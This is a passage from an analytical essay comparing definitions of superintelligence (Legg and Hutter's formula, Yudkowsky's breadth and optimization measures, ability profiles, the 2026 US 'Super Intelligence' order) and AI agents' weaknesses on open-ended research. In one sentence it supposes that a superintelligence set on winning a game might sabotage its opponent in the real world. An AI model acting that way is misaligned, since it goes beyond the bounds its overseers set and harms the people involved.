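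AI agents can also give a poor return on problems with a clear score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimates that each further 1 per cent reduction costs roughly $2,500 in human work. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent, while two older models made no real progress. METR has also found that, in general, agents are cheaper than people on small budgets but fall behind on large ones. The estimate of human costs is rough, and newer models may do better.

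On the research questions, the agents mostly failed to use the computing time they had. More reasoning helped up to a point, since trial runs without it produced much worse writing and shallower literature reviews. But Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more days or money would have changed the outcome, and the unspent budgets support this view. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one.

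Computing time might help less with writing a research paper than with solving an Erdős problem. An agent working on an Erdős problem can fix its proof and resubmit it to the checker until it passes, while an agent writing a paper gets only opinions and has to decide which ones matter. The clerk has the same difficulty in ranking plans.

It is hard to remove the extra computing steps completely, because even an immediate answer from a large model takes a huge number of steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* comes close by making Astra answer without first writing out its reasoning. Astra's 50 per cent time horizon on that set of tasks was still probably 15 to 40 minutes, so some of its ability doesn't depend on long written reasoning.

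### A missing ability or a lack of practice

If models do worse on open-ended problems than on equally difficult well-defined ones, one explanation is that they lack an ability, which would support the proposal. The research agents had time, money, fair criticism and the tools to start again, but they still didn't recognise that their approach had failed. More speed wouldn't obviously have helped, so recognising such a failure looks like the distinct ability that the third reading requires.

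The researchers disagree, however, about what the ability is. Kirgis and colleagues call it creative problem solving, while some of their co-authors prefer to say that the agents got locked into an early belief. The design may also have encouraged the failure, because the agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had nothing worth publishing. The weakness also appears on well-defined problems. Kirgis and colleagues mention an experiment in which several leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned, but didn't improve. A board game has fixed rules and a definite winner, so the missing ability may be learning from one's own failures, whether or not the goal is clear.

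The other explanation is that developers train models mainly on work that a program can mark. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This is easy with code and mathematics but much harder with a choice of research topic, where success may take years to show. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that METR's tasks can be scored automatically, so they are the kind on which this training works best. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly ties the reasoning of current models to subjects where they have enough knowledge and exact feedback. It reports that Google's Gemini 3, when given puzzles from an earlier set, used that set's number code for colours although the prompt never mentioned it, which suggests that its training included such puzzles.

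Grading may also explain some of the gap. A proof checker accepts any correct proof, however ugly, but the research papers lost marks for dense writing and would have exceeded the conference's page limit. Human judges also disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. Such disagreement can't explain scores of 1 and 2, but it would matter for better papers.

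Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes METR's work at Anthropic, another AI company. METR estimates that AI capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing research work. Anthropic redacted some of the key findings. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't contradict Kirgis and colleagues, because people at the company can choose the questions and discard the bad ideas while the models do the engineering. But it suggests that a system can be very useful in solving an open-ended problem without being able to solve one alone.

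Both explanations can be true, since models may lack the ability because they weren't trained for it. If open-ended problems need an ability of their own, the third reading of the criterion identifies something important about minds. If models fail at them only because developers haven't yet found a way to reward success, it identifies a gap in current training that may close. AI reviewers that reliably recognised bad research could supply the missing reward. In the experiment, one outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but since both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether it would have accepted a good one.

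An experiment could separate vagueness from difficulty by giving agents the same problem in two forms. One group would get the question about detecting changes in data as Kirgis and colleagues posed it, and another would get it with fixed data sets and a formula for scoring each detector. The factors, the budget and the model would stay the same, and the human authors would judge the detectors without knowing which group had produced each one. If the second group did much better, the vagueness of the goal would be the likely cause. Repeating the comparison with ten times the computing budget would show whether speed can make up the difference.

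## Other definitions of superintelligence judged by the same cases

Even if ill-defined problems turn out to need a separate ability, that ability is a good criterion of superintelligence only if it sorts minds better than the rival definitions do. Some of those definitions came from people worried about what a very capable machine might do, and another came from two computer scientists who wanted a formula that could compare a fly with a robot. In September 2026 the American government adopted the word "superintelligence", mainly as a new name for artificial intelligence.

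### Outdoing people at everything

Good and Bostrom both require a superintelligence to outdo people in nearly every domain. Good's reason was that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. But this argument requires superiority in only one domain, because a system that was brilliant at designing AI and bad at everything else could start the same process. Bostrom's reason fits his definition better. He says, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, that some profound issues arise only with machines general enough to "substitute for humans across the board".

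Taken literally, Good's definition asks for something impossible. Two sensible players always draw at noughts and crosses, so no machine can far surpass people at it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, avoids this problem by grading performance separately in each domain:

- optimal, if nothing could do better
- strongly superhuman, if it is better than all humans by a significant margin
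- weakly superhuman, if it beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time
- par-human, if it does about as well as most humans
- subhuman, if it does worse than most humans

Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. At noughts and crosses it only has to be optimal. He adds that if it badly wanted to win a real game, it might sabotage the other player, since it has more options in the real world than on the board.

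His account also suggests a test that needs no scale. People should not be able to predict the direction of a superintelligence's errors, for example that it will underestimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun by 10 per cent because hydrogen atoms are light. Nor should they be able to think of a plan that serves its goals better than its own. A single clear improvement by a human therefore counts against the claim that a system is superintelligent. With an epidemic plan, though, critics would first have to agree on the goals and then show that their alternative was better.

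The main weakness of the breadth definitions is the word "domain", because there is no agreed list of cognitive domains. Bostrom's "virtually all" also allows unspecified exceptions. Chen warns that a definition may be imprecise if it relies heavily on words such as "broad", "deep" or "complex". This warning applies equally to "virtually all domains" and "many interacting factors".

### Legg and Hutter's formula

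Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that did not use people as the yardstick. They started from the informal idea of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their set-up, the environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds each time with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the result, and gets a dollar if it was right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are heavily biased towards heads, a good agent will notice and start guessing two.

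The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

The symbols mean:

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the chance of each possible observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never total more than 1.
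- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra digit.
- Σ means that we add up the results, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

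The real sum has infinitely many terms, but two are enough to show how it works. The first environment is a button game simplified from one of Legg and Hutter's. The agent presses "up" or "down" each round and earns a reward if it switches buttons. The rewards on offer are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The second environment is chess, with a reward of 1 for beating a strong opponent. The program lengths are invented.

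| | Button game | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Program length, K | 5 | 20 |
| Weight, 2^(−K) | 1/32 | 1/1,048,576 |
| Expected reward of a simple learner | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expected reward of a chess program | 0 | 0.9 |

The learner misses the first reward, notices the pattern and collects the rest, which add up to 0.5. The chess program presses "up" every time and earns nothing. So:

- learner: 0.5/32 + 0 = 0.0156
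- chess program: 0 + 0.9/1,048,576 = 0.00000086

The learner scores about 18,000 times as much, although it has only worked out that it should alternate. Legg and Hutter similarly say that Deep Blue would score very low, because it would miss even trivial patterns outside chess.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward a preference for simple explanations. Almost everyone says 10 comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, though a polynomial can produce those four numbers and then 58. They regard preferring the simpler rule as part of intelligence. But their weighting emphasizes nearly the reverse of what the multi-factor criterion does. If describing an epidemic takes 100 more binary digits than describing the button game, the epidemic gets about 10³⁰ times less weight.

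Legg and Hutter also point out that a complex environment can be easy. They imagine one with complex relationships between actions and observations that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They suggest calling a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. This is a better measure than a count of factors. By this measure, the problem of the thirty towns along a road is easy despite the billion possible plans, because a short program can find the best one. No general method can find the length of the shortest program, so we can't calculate either this measure of difficulty or Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter propose approximating Υ by testing agents on a sample of randomly generated environments.

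The formula treats speed much as the proposal does. It counts rounds, not seconds, and the environment waits for each move, so an agent that makes the same moves a million times faster gets the same score. Memory, however, can affect the score. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that keeps statistics on single actions with one that keeps them on the last two actions, and only the second can learn to alternate in a game like the one above.

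AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that might explain what it has seen, weights each by its simplicity, works out every possible future, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. The method is brute force and takes only a few lines to state. No computer could carry it out exactly, because K can't be computed. Even if K could be computed, Legg and Hutter say, working out the expected rewards accurately would be infeasible in practice. If AIXI is the ideal superintelligence, unlimited speed and memory are enough once a mind has one simple, general method, which is hard to reconcile with the view that speed and memory don't count.

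The formula sets no threshold score for superintelligence. It also doesn't account for disagreement about goals, because the environment always supplies a definite reward. An agent may have to discover what earns the reward, as in the ARC games, but someone else has already settled the trade-offs between goals, such as how many months of schooling a life is worth.

The choice of reference machine is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a different machine could describe chess in 5 digits but needed 20 for the button game. The chess program would then score 0.028 and the learner 0.0000005, which reverses their order. Legg and Hutter acknowledge the problem but expect it to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple. Leike and Hutter, however, concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the measure is entirely subjective.

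### Selection, prediction and steering

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby suggested in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that intellectual power may be the power of appropriate selection. Someone solving a puzzle about how many apples John has in his sack has to select one number from all the possible ones. An epidemic planner with ten on-or-off measures has to select one plan from 1,024.

Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure this in a 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. If N outcomes were possible and M of them are at least as good as the one achieved, then

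optimization power = log₂(N/M) bits.

If only four of the planner's 1,024 plans are at least as good as the one it chose, counting the chosen plan, the planner has exerted log₂(1,024/4), or 8 bits, of optimization.

This number doesn't reflect interactions. Finding the best setting for 30 measures takes 30 bits whether the measures interact or the planner can settle each one separately. A calculator also scores very well, since multiplying two ten-digit numbers picks one answer out of about 10²⁰, which is 66 bits. Even a planner with no method can get about 20 bits by trying a million plans at random and keeping the best, so speed directly increases optimization power.

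In another post from 2008, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, not raw optimization power. "Cross-domain" excludes the calculator, and "efficient" means dividing the result by the resources used. This division is probably the closest any rival comes to the proposal's aim of crediting only success that speed and memory don't explain. Strangely, though, a mind that used a thousand times a person's energy to do ten times as much would count as less intelligent than the person. Legg and Hutter reject efficiency as part of the definition for a similar reason. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller.

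Chen prefers a definition based on prediction, which has the advantage that anyone can check a forecast, such as one of hospital admissions, against the actual number. But prediction alone doesn't explain how a mind gets from a forecast to useful behaviour. A planner who foresaw every outbreak but did nothing would help no one. Chen therefore combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it, which he calls "gainability".

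Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar division in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describing intelligence as predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. They define a superintelligence as much better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering, wherever there is room for much improvement. Because of the last condition, a system could fail to forecast a particular afternoon's weather three months ahead and still qualify. The words "almost every" are also essential, since GraphCast predicts the weather better than any person and nobody thinks that this makes it a superintelligence.

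None of these definitions excludes speed or memory, and Chen notes a difficulty with excluding memory. We can say that a computer's memory is full or that someone should add more, but we can't say this of a person's memory. The word "memory" in a definition may therefore refer to different things for computers and people. If the proposal means a computer's disk, the human equivalent might be access to a library.

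### A profile of abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues count speed and memory explicitly. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To test for it, they use ten components drawn from psychologists' research on human abilities. Each is worth 10 per cent of the score:

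- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Speed and the three kinds of memory make up 40 per cent of the total score. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 at 57 per cent, and gave both models zero for storing long-term memories. It makes sense to include speed and memory, since an assistant who forgot every client overnight would be of limited use, however well they reasoned.

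This defines roughly human-level ability, so a system with full marks need not be superintelligent. Extending it would mean deciding how far above a person each component must go. A computer can easily have a memory span of a billion digits, while ten is good for a human, but it isn't clear that the longer span is worth many times more. Weighting the components equally is also a choice. Dawes could defend equal weights by checking his predictions against students' later grades, but "general intelligence" has no separate outcome to check against.

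### The word in public use

Campaigners mostly use the breadth definition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it is safe. The statement described superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

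American officials now use the word differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that President Trump had signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a guide to the order by the law firm Arnold & Porter, "Super Intelligence" for now means what "artificial intelligence" means in existing federal law. That law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, so a chess program or a film recommender could qualify.

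According to Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, the order's reason for the new name is that current systems go well beyond what people envisioned when they coined "artificial intelligence" decades ago. This compares the systems with old expectations, not with human performance. Trump's explanation, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, was that "the word super is the best word of all and it's the simplest".

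On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The long passages that IANS quotes cover internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, but don't define the term. A definition is hardly necessary, because the companies promise to monitor their models during training and deployment without first deciding whether a model is superintelligent.

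The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, though only Congress can change the statute. Arnold & Porter points out that a broader or narrower definition could change which products existing laws cover. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that Trump later said the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the term mandatory, which could lead to a lawsuit over compelled speech. The official usage is fairly exact by Carnap's standards because it refers to a legal text, but it differs greatly from what people had meant by superintelligence.

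### Five cases

We can judge the definitions by the same cases: the calculator, the chess program, an ordinary human mind that runs a million times faster, and a large company.

The fifth case is a system that is superb at ill-defined problems, but only in medicine. Suppose an 85-year-old woman has heart failure and weak kidneys. The drug that clears fluid from her lungs may damage her kidneys further, and she cares more about getting to her granddaughter's wedding than about living as long as possible. The system advises such patients far better than any doctor, but it can't plan a bus timetable.

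The first row of the table uses the full proposal, which includes many factors, interactions between them and an ill-defined problem. The optimization row uses Yudkowsky's cross-domain version.

| Definition | Calculator | Chess program | Fast human mind | Large company | Medicine-only system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor criterion | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Breadth | No | No | Probably | No | No |
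| Legg and Hutter | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Optimization | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Prediction and steering | No | No | Probably | No | No |
| Ability profile | No | No | No | No | No |
| US official usage | Probably not | Probably | Only on a machine | No | Yes |

Every definition except the official usage excludes the calculator and the chess program. These cases make the proposal appealing, but they give no reason to prefer it to the other definitions that exclude them. If the proposal required only interacting factors, it would do worse than those definitions, because it would count both machines as superintelligent.

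The proposal makes solving multi-factor problems the criterion of superintelligence and excludes speed, but these two claims conflict in the case of the fast human mind. Given a week to plan for an epidemic, it would have about 19,000 years to think, and would probably produce a far better plan than any government could. It would then meet the criterion, though its only advantage is speed. Someone who holds the proposal has to give up one of the claims. I think the speed claim should go, because a plan's value to a city doesn't depend on how long the work felt to the planner.

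Definitions based on breadth probably include this fast but otherwise ordinary mind, and Bostrom lists speed as one form of superintelligence. But extra time may not help with everything. An ordinary person might not write a great poem in 19,000 years. An ordinary memory also wouldn't hold all that the mind had learned over that time, so it would depend heavily on notes. The same doubts apply to prediction and steering.

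Under Legg and Hutter's formula, the fast mind scores the same as any other person if it only makes the same moves sooner, but it will probably score higher if it thinks for years before each move. Under the optimization definition, it is extraordinarily efficient if we divide by time, but no better than anyone else if we divide by mental steps. An ability profile would give it higher marks for speed and perhaps for some timed tests, but most of the profile would remain ordinary.

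The large company is disputed because it is unclear who counts as "people". No individual could design a modern airliner, which has a vast number of interacting parts and conflicting goals such as low weight, low cost and safety. An aircraft manufacturer is far better at this ill-defined problem than any one person, but it can't be better than people working together, because it is itself a group of people working together. Something similar holds for Legg and Hutter's formula and for optimization. A company that gave each task to the employee who was best at it would do at least as well on each task as that employee, but perhaps not much better, and it would use far more resources.

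Definitions that require breadth give a clearer answer, since a company's size doesn't help with everything. In 1999 Kasparov played a game of chess against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet with advice from strong young players. He won, although he later admitted reading the other side's public discussions. Splitting up the work is little use in chess, because the value of each move depends on all the others.

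The medicine-only system is the most informative case because the multi-factor criterion gives a different result from nearly all its rivals. Under that criterion, the system is superintelligent if "ill-defined problems" means some such problems, but not if it means such problems in general. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses a category that fits this case, the philosopher Susan Schneider's "savant" systems, which are superhuman in restricted applications and far below people elsewhere. Schneider groups them with superintelligence under "hyperintelligence", but doesn't call them superintelligent. Her usage seems closest to ordinary use. We can say that the system is superintelligent at medicine, just as we can say that someone is a genius at chess without meaning that they are a genius in general.

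A defender could again reply that no such system is possible, because advising the patient well requires understanding travel, family quarrels, money and fear. But AI systems have often had surprising gaps in their abilities.

The obvious fix is to require success at nearly every kind of ill-defined, multi-factor problem. The criterion then gives the usual verdict on the medicine-only system, but its breadth requirement comes from the rival definitions. Unlike Bostrom's definition, it would still leave out other kinds of problems. A mind that ran cities, hospitals and armies far better than people, but proved theorems no better than a good student, would meet the revised criterion and might not meet Bostrom's.

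### Whether intelligence has a single scale

All this assumes that we can say when one mind is better than another, which the technology writer Kevin Kelly denies in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He thinks that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If it had only one, we could rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and nobody can. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, a calculator excels at arithmetic, and a search engine has indexed more pages than anyone could read. Kelly's list of possible future minds includes one like ours but faster, and a slow one that relies on vast memory, "dim but extremely wide". He expects people to call some of these superhuman, but thinks "different" would be more accurate.

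Kelly also argues that a general-purpose mind can't match specialised ones at everything, because engineering always involves trade-offs. This may be true, but breadth definitions compare a superintelligence with people, not with the best specialised machine for each job. A generalist could lose to a chess program and still beat every human at chess, and it could also use the chess program.

In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related objection to defining superintelligence as a very high IQ. People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this as a single number, general intelligence or "g". Pinker accepts that g is useful for comparing people, but likens it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of a car. Cars with powerful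 engines often have good sound systems too, but that doesn't tell us how engines work or how to build a supercar. If superintelligence meant a very high IQ, he says, we would have had it since the 1970s, when simple programs could already recall strings of digits far better than people and beat them at several other parts of IQ tests.

Pinker also compares superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can imagine flight, X-ray vision and great strength in one body, and would recognise the combination if they saw it. But no single physiology produces all three, and engineers have built aircraft, X-ray machines and cranes separately.

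Aaronson replies that someone in the nineteenth century could have objected to computers in the same way. People then had no obvious reason to expect a single device to play music, send messages, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations, yet computers do all of these. He adds that evolution limited the human brain's size and energy use and never selected it for number theory, so we have little reason to think the brain is near the physical limit. These are good reasons to think a much better mind is possible, but they don't provide a way to measure one.

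Aaronson suggests that a superintelligence would exceed John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. He says he doesn't mean "mere memory or calculation speed". This is similar to the proposal, but von Neumann is an awkward example for it because he was also famous for doing long calculations in his head and reciting books he had read years earlier. It is hard to know how much of his insight depended on these abilities.

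Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the objection most carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list and weight them, so for any formula that combines them into one score, another equally plausible formula gives a very different result.

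Suppose system X scores 9 for planning and 3 for mathematics, while system Y scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, Y has the higher average, 6.5 to 6. If planning counts double, X has the higher average, 7 to 6. Nothing about the two systems determines which weights are right. This is a strong objection to any definition that adds up scores, including the ability profile and Legg and Hutter's formula, where changing the reference machine changes the weights.

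This objection is much weaker against Yudkowsky's definition. A system Z that scores 10 and 9 beats both X and Y under any positive weights. In general, a mind that is ahead in every domain is also ahead on every such weighted average, so we don't need a single scale to call it better. The objection applies a little more to Bostrom's "virtually all", because we have to decide whether the exceptions are important.

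Yudkowsky and Soares offer another reply in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity, but say the same is true of animals, and people are still far ahead of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees may even be better at some tasks. In a 2007 experiment by Inoue and Matsuzawa, a young chimpanzee did better than university students at remembering where numerals had briefly appeared on a screen, though people later did about as well with practice. Whichever species is better at this task, the human lead is still obvious from achievements such as hospitals, which chimpanzees don't have. The comparison shows that a gap can be obvious without a scale to measure it, but it doesn't help with close cases, such as a machine that is far ahead of us in half the domains and behind in the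 rest.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is much more likely to remain a mixture of superhuman strengths and odd failures than to produce a system that outperforms people at virtually everything. They also warn against reading too much into a single failure. An image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle looks stupid to us, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

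The multi-factor criterion handles these uneven machines better than the breadth definitions do. A system could meet it by running cities far better than any government, even if it failed the strawberry case, whereas Yudkowsky's definition would exclude the system for one weak domain. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about the future, the breadth definitions may never apply to any system.

But the problem of weights is worse for the criterion than for Yudkowsky's definition. The criterion has to rank problems by how many factors they have, how strongly those factors interact and how vague the goal is, and nobody knows how much vagueness counts as much as one more interaction. The Technium points out that we have no working measure of whether a cucumber or a Boeing 747 is more complex. Complex problems also don't all test the same ability. In the experiments with simulated systems, people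 who managed one system well were often mediocre at managing another. The criterion could avoid the weights by requiring a mind to be far ahead of people on every kind of complex problem, but then a machine that ran cities brilliantly and hospitals badly would fail.
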